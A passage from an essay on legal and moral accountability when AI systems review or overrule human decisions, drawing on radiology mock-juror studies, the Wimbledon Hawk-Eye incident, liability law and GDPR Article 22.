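In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because everyone else's percentage rises if the AI's share disappears and the others keep their proportions. After allowing for that, blame still shifted towards the victim or the user in 27 per cent of the answers. None of the cases involved an AI reviewer, but a doctor who follows a false warning from one is also a user, and the patient is the victim. Under some American rules, a victim who is partly at fault receives less money or none.

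### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

People who expect blame for overruling a machine have a reason to agree with it. *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*Nature Health*, March 2026), examined how large that blame might be. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers gave 282 mock jurors an invented case in which a radiologist missed bleeding on a scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

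In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 per cent of those who read the first version found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent of those who read the second. With about 140 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

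Only the second version is a case of AI review. An organisation that has people decide first may therefore protect them from some of the blame for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment can't show whether the jurors valued the independent first reading or just the extra effort, because the radiologist who read first also read twice. Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors found a breach.

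The participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Every participant also knew that the AI had been right, but a radiologist looking at a flag does not know whether it is correct. AJMC (2026), a health care news site, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleeding too.

An earlier experiment by the same group covered that situation to answer a different question. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third when the researchers told them how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. A court may therefore judge a person less harshly if it hears the error rates of the AI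 that reviewed their decision, which a clinic can provide if it has measured them.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists face pressure to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and a radiologist is 98 per cent sure that each flag is false. If that confidence is accurate, giving way every time finds about 2 real problems and sends about 98 healthy patients for further tests. That may be worthwhile if the AI has flagged bleeding in the brain and the test is another scan, but perhaps not if it has flagged a slow-growing spot on the lung and the test is a biopsy that can injure the patient. Giving way is legally safer for the radiologist in both cases, because few patients sue over an unnecessary test.

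However, fear of liability can also lead physicians to disregard AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), most of the physicians interviewed described completely disregarding an AI system that disagreed with them, because they thought following it might expose them to additional liability. A physician in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) thought the prescriber remains fully liable whatever the tool recommends. These physicians worried about having to defend an AI's recommendation in court, but the mock-juror results suggest they should worry at least as much about ignoring a recommendation that turns out to be right.

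A hospital can reduce the pressure in its own investigations by having specialists assess a doctor's override from the file as it stood at the time, without telling them what happened to the patient. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on using drone swarms in emergencies, recommends logging what an operator could see when approving a decision. Such logs would make this assessment possible. The specialists should also assess some cases in which the doctor deferred to the AI, because staff will learn that agreeing is safe if the hospital examines only overrides.

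### When everyone shares the responsibility

A system-centred design protects the doctor from becoming a crumple zone, but if the clinic, the supplier, the doctor and the regulator all share responsibility, each can blame the others. Bovens calls this the *problem of many hands* and describes several ways to assign responsibility. A court can hold the organisation itself to account. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone and leave that person to deal with subordinates internally. It can hold any member responsible for the whole, which is rarely fair, since a receptionist could then have to answer for a cancelled prescription. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution.

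The last approach is the fairest but needs the most evidence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more often a person intervenes in an AI system's work, the more influence the person has, but the harder the process becomes to predict and explain. For example, after a doctor and a reviewer have exchanged arguments five times, investigators may struggle to tell whose idea the final treatment was.

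One reply is to name an owner for each part of the arrangement before anything goes wrong. A clinic might name one manager to set the threshold for warnings, another to approve new versions of the software, and a third to determine which decisions the reviewer may reverse. Naming owners only helps if they have the power to act. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that people who supervise AI agents without adequate knowledge or control become "liability sponges", and want organisations to assign oversight only along with the time, training and authority to do it. An owner who can't switch the reviewer off would take the blame for errors without being able to stop them. *Judges-in-the-loop* likewise concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for the judges who use it to do alone.

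Owners can also have a duty of assurance, which means producing evidence that the reviewer works and keeping it up to date. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to the records of any incident and have someone independent examine them. Under such a duty, a medical council could penalise a manager for skipping the monthly test even if nobody can reconstruct why the reviewer flagged a particular prescription. This closes much of the gap that Matthias described, because the manager controls whether the test takes place.

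The remaining answer is organisational liability, which lets a patient claim from the clinic without identifying who there made the mistake. American employers are already liable for their employees' negligence at work, and Nguyen and colleagues discuss making companies liable for their AI systems in the same way. They also consider *joint and several liability*, under which the victim can collect all the damages from any one of the parties at fault. This helps a patient whose clinic has money but whose software supplier has gone bankrupt.

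The makers of AI systems can also be liable. European Union rules let people injured by a defective AI product released on or after 9 December 2026 claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault in certain discrimination claims between an AI system's developer and the organisation that uses it, according to how much each contributed.

Liability gets patients compensated, but a large company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business and never explain what went wrong. To be fully accountable, an organisation therefore needs both a budget for compensation and a named person who can explain the decision and change the system.

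### Wimbledon without line judges

Wimbledon tested these ideas in July 2025, when Hawk-Eye replaced its line judges for the first time. Hawk-Eye made the calls itself, so it had no human calls to review. But the club still relied on people to notice if the system stopped working.

During a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone switched off the ball tracking by mistake, and nobody noticed for three points. Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when Kartal hit a ball clearly long, and no call came. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, had the point replayed, although Pavlyuchenkova said he later told her he thought the ball was out. Kartal won the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the set and the match.

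KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025) reports that the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, blamed human error and repeatedly insisted that the system had worked "optimally". She also faulted Helwerth and two officials who should have told him that the tracking was off. The presidential commission had praised the equipment at Three Mile Island in much the same way. But a system that can be off for three points before anyone notices has a design fault, however well its cameras work. The club's remedy supports this. Hours after Bolton spoke, the club announced that operators could no longer switch off the tracking manually.

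However, the officials were more than crumple zones, because Helwerth could have called the ball out himself, just as he had ruled on the two points before. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* distinguishes overseers who make the final decision from those who operate the system, because they are accountable in different ways. Helwerth had to answer for the missing call, the operators for the missing camera tracking, and the club for a switch that one person could press unnoticed.

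Bolton faced questions on the club's behalf, as Bovens's hierarchical approach requires, and the club changed the system within a day. But she couldn't explain how the mistake had happened, and declined to say who had made it or whether that person would face consequences. The club did more to protect later players than to answer to Pavlyuchenkova, who was never awarded the point.

### Are some decisions owed a human?

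Line calls rarely change anyone's life. For decisions that do, Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving them to a machine can wrong people even if the machine is right and someone answers for its mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have special duties to the people whose lives they decide about.
2. Those people are owed *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that every person deserves simply as a human moral agent.
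3. To show it in a grave decision, someone must bear its moral weight, by endorsing the judgement as their own while understanding what it means for this particular life.
4. An AI system can't do this, since it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which cases. She adds that people who hand over such decisions gradually lose their sense of responsibility for their own society. She accepts that someone might prefer a machine if they have good reason to fear biased judges.

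The third premise is partly right, because a defendant who receives a life sentence from a screen has a complaint that a tennis player does not. But a judge with sixty cases to hear in a day may bear very little moral weight, and a defendant wrongly jailed by an attentive judge may take little comfort from the attention. Susienka goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since doctors and judges also draw on what happened to similar people. Susienka cites Aziz Huq's 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision* in support, but Huq rejects a general right of this kind and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

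Even if Susienka's argument is correct, an AI reviewer that only comments doesn't violate the right. The judge has already decided with the defendant in the room, and a warning prompts the judge to reconsider the case. A hold doesn't violate it either, provided the second judge really considers the case. But a judge who adopts the reviewer's correction without reaching the same conclusion themselves is only reporting a machine's decision. Susienka doubts that the power to override is enough to prevent this, because people under pressure seldom use it. A Chinese judge who has to justify every deviation to the court's leaders is under that pressure.

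Automatic reversal violates the right if it adds a year to a sentence. The objection is weaker when the AI reviewer cuts an unlawful four-year term to the legal maximum of three, because the machine is applying a limit that the legislature set. A judge could still sign the correction and tell the prisoner, with little extra work.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a limited right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

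If a benefits clerk considers an AI comment and then decides, the decision isn't solely automated. If the AI automatically reverses a clerk's decision, the reversal probably is solely automated, because the machine alone produced the decision that takes effect. The case is harder when a clerk accepts every AI correction. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 of the GDPR might cover an AI reviewer whose corrections clerks always accept, even though a clerk signs each one.

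Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 22 for taking too little account of the different ways a person can be involved. They call the weakest *trivial monitoring*, in which the person can stop the process but can't otherwise affect its result. A clerk who can only approve the AI's correction or leave the claim undecided is in that position, and so can't reconsider the decision when an applicant asks.
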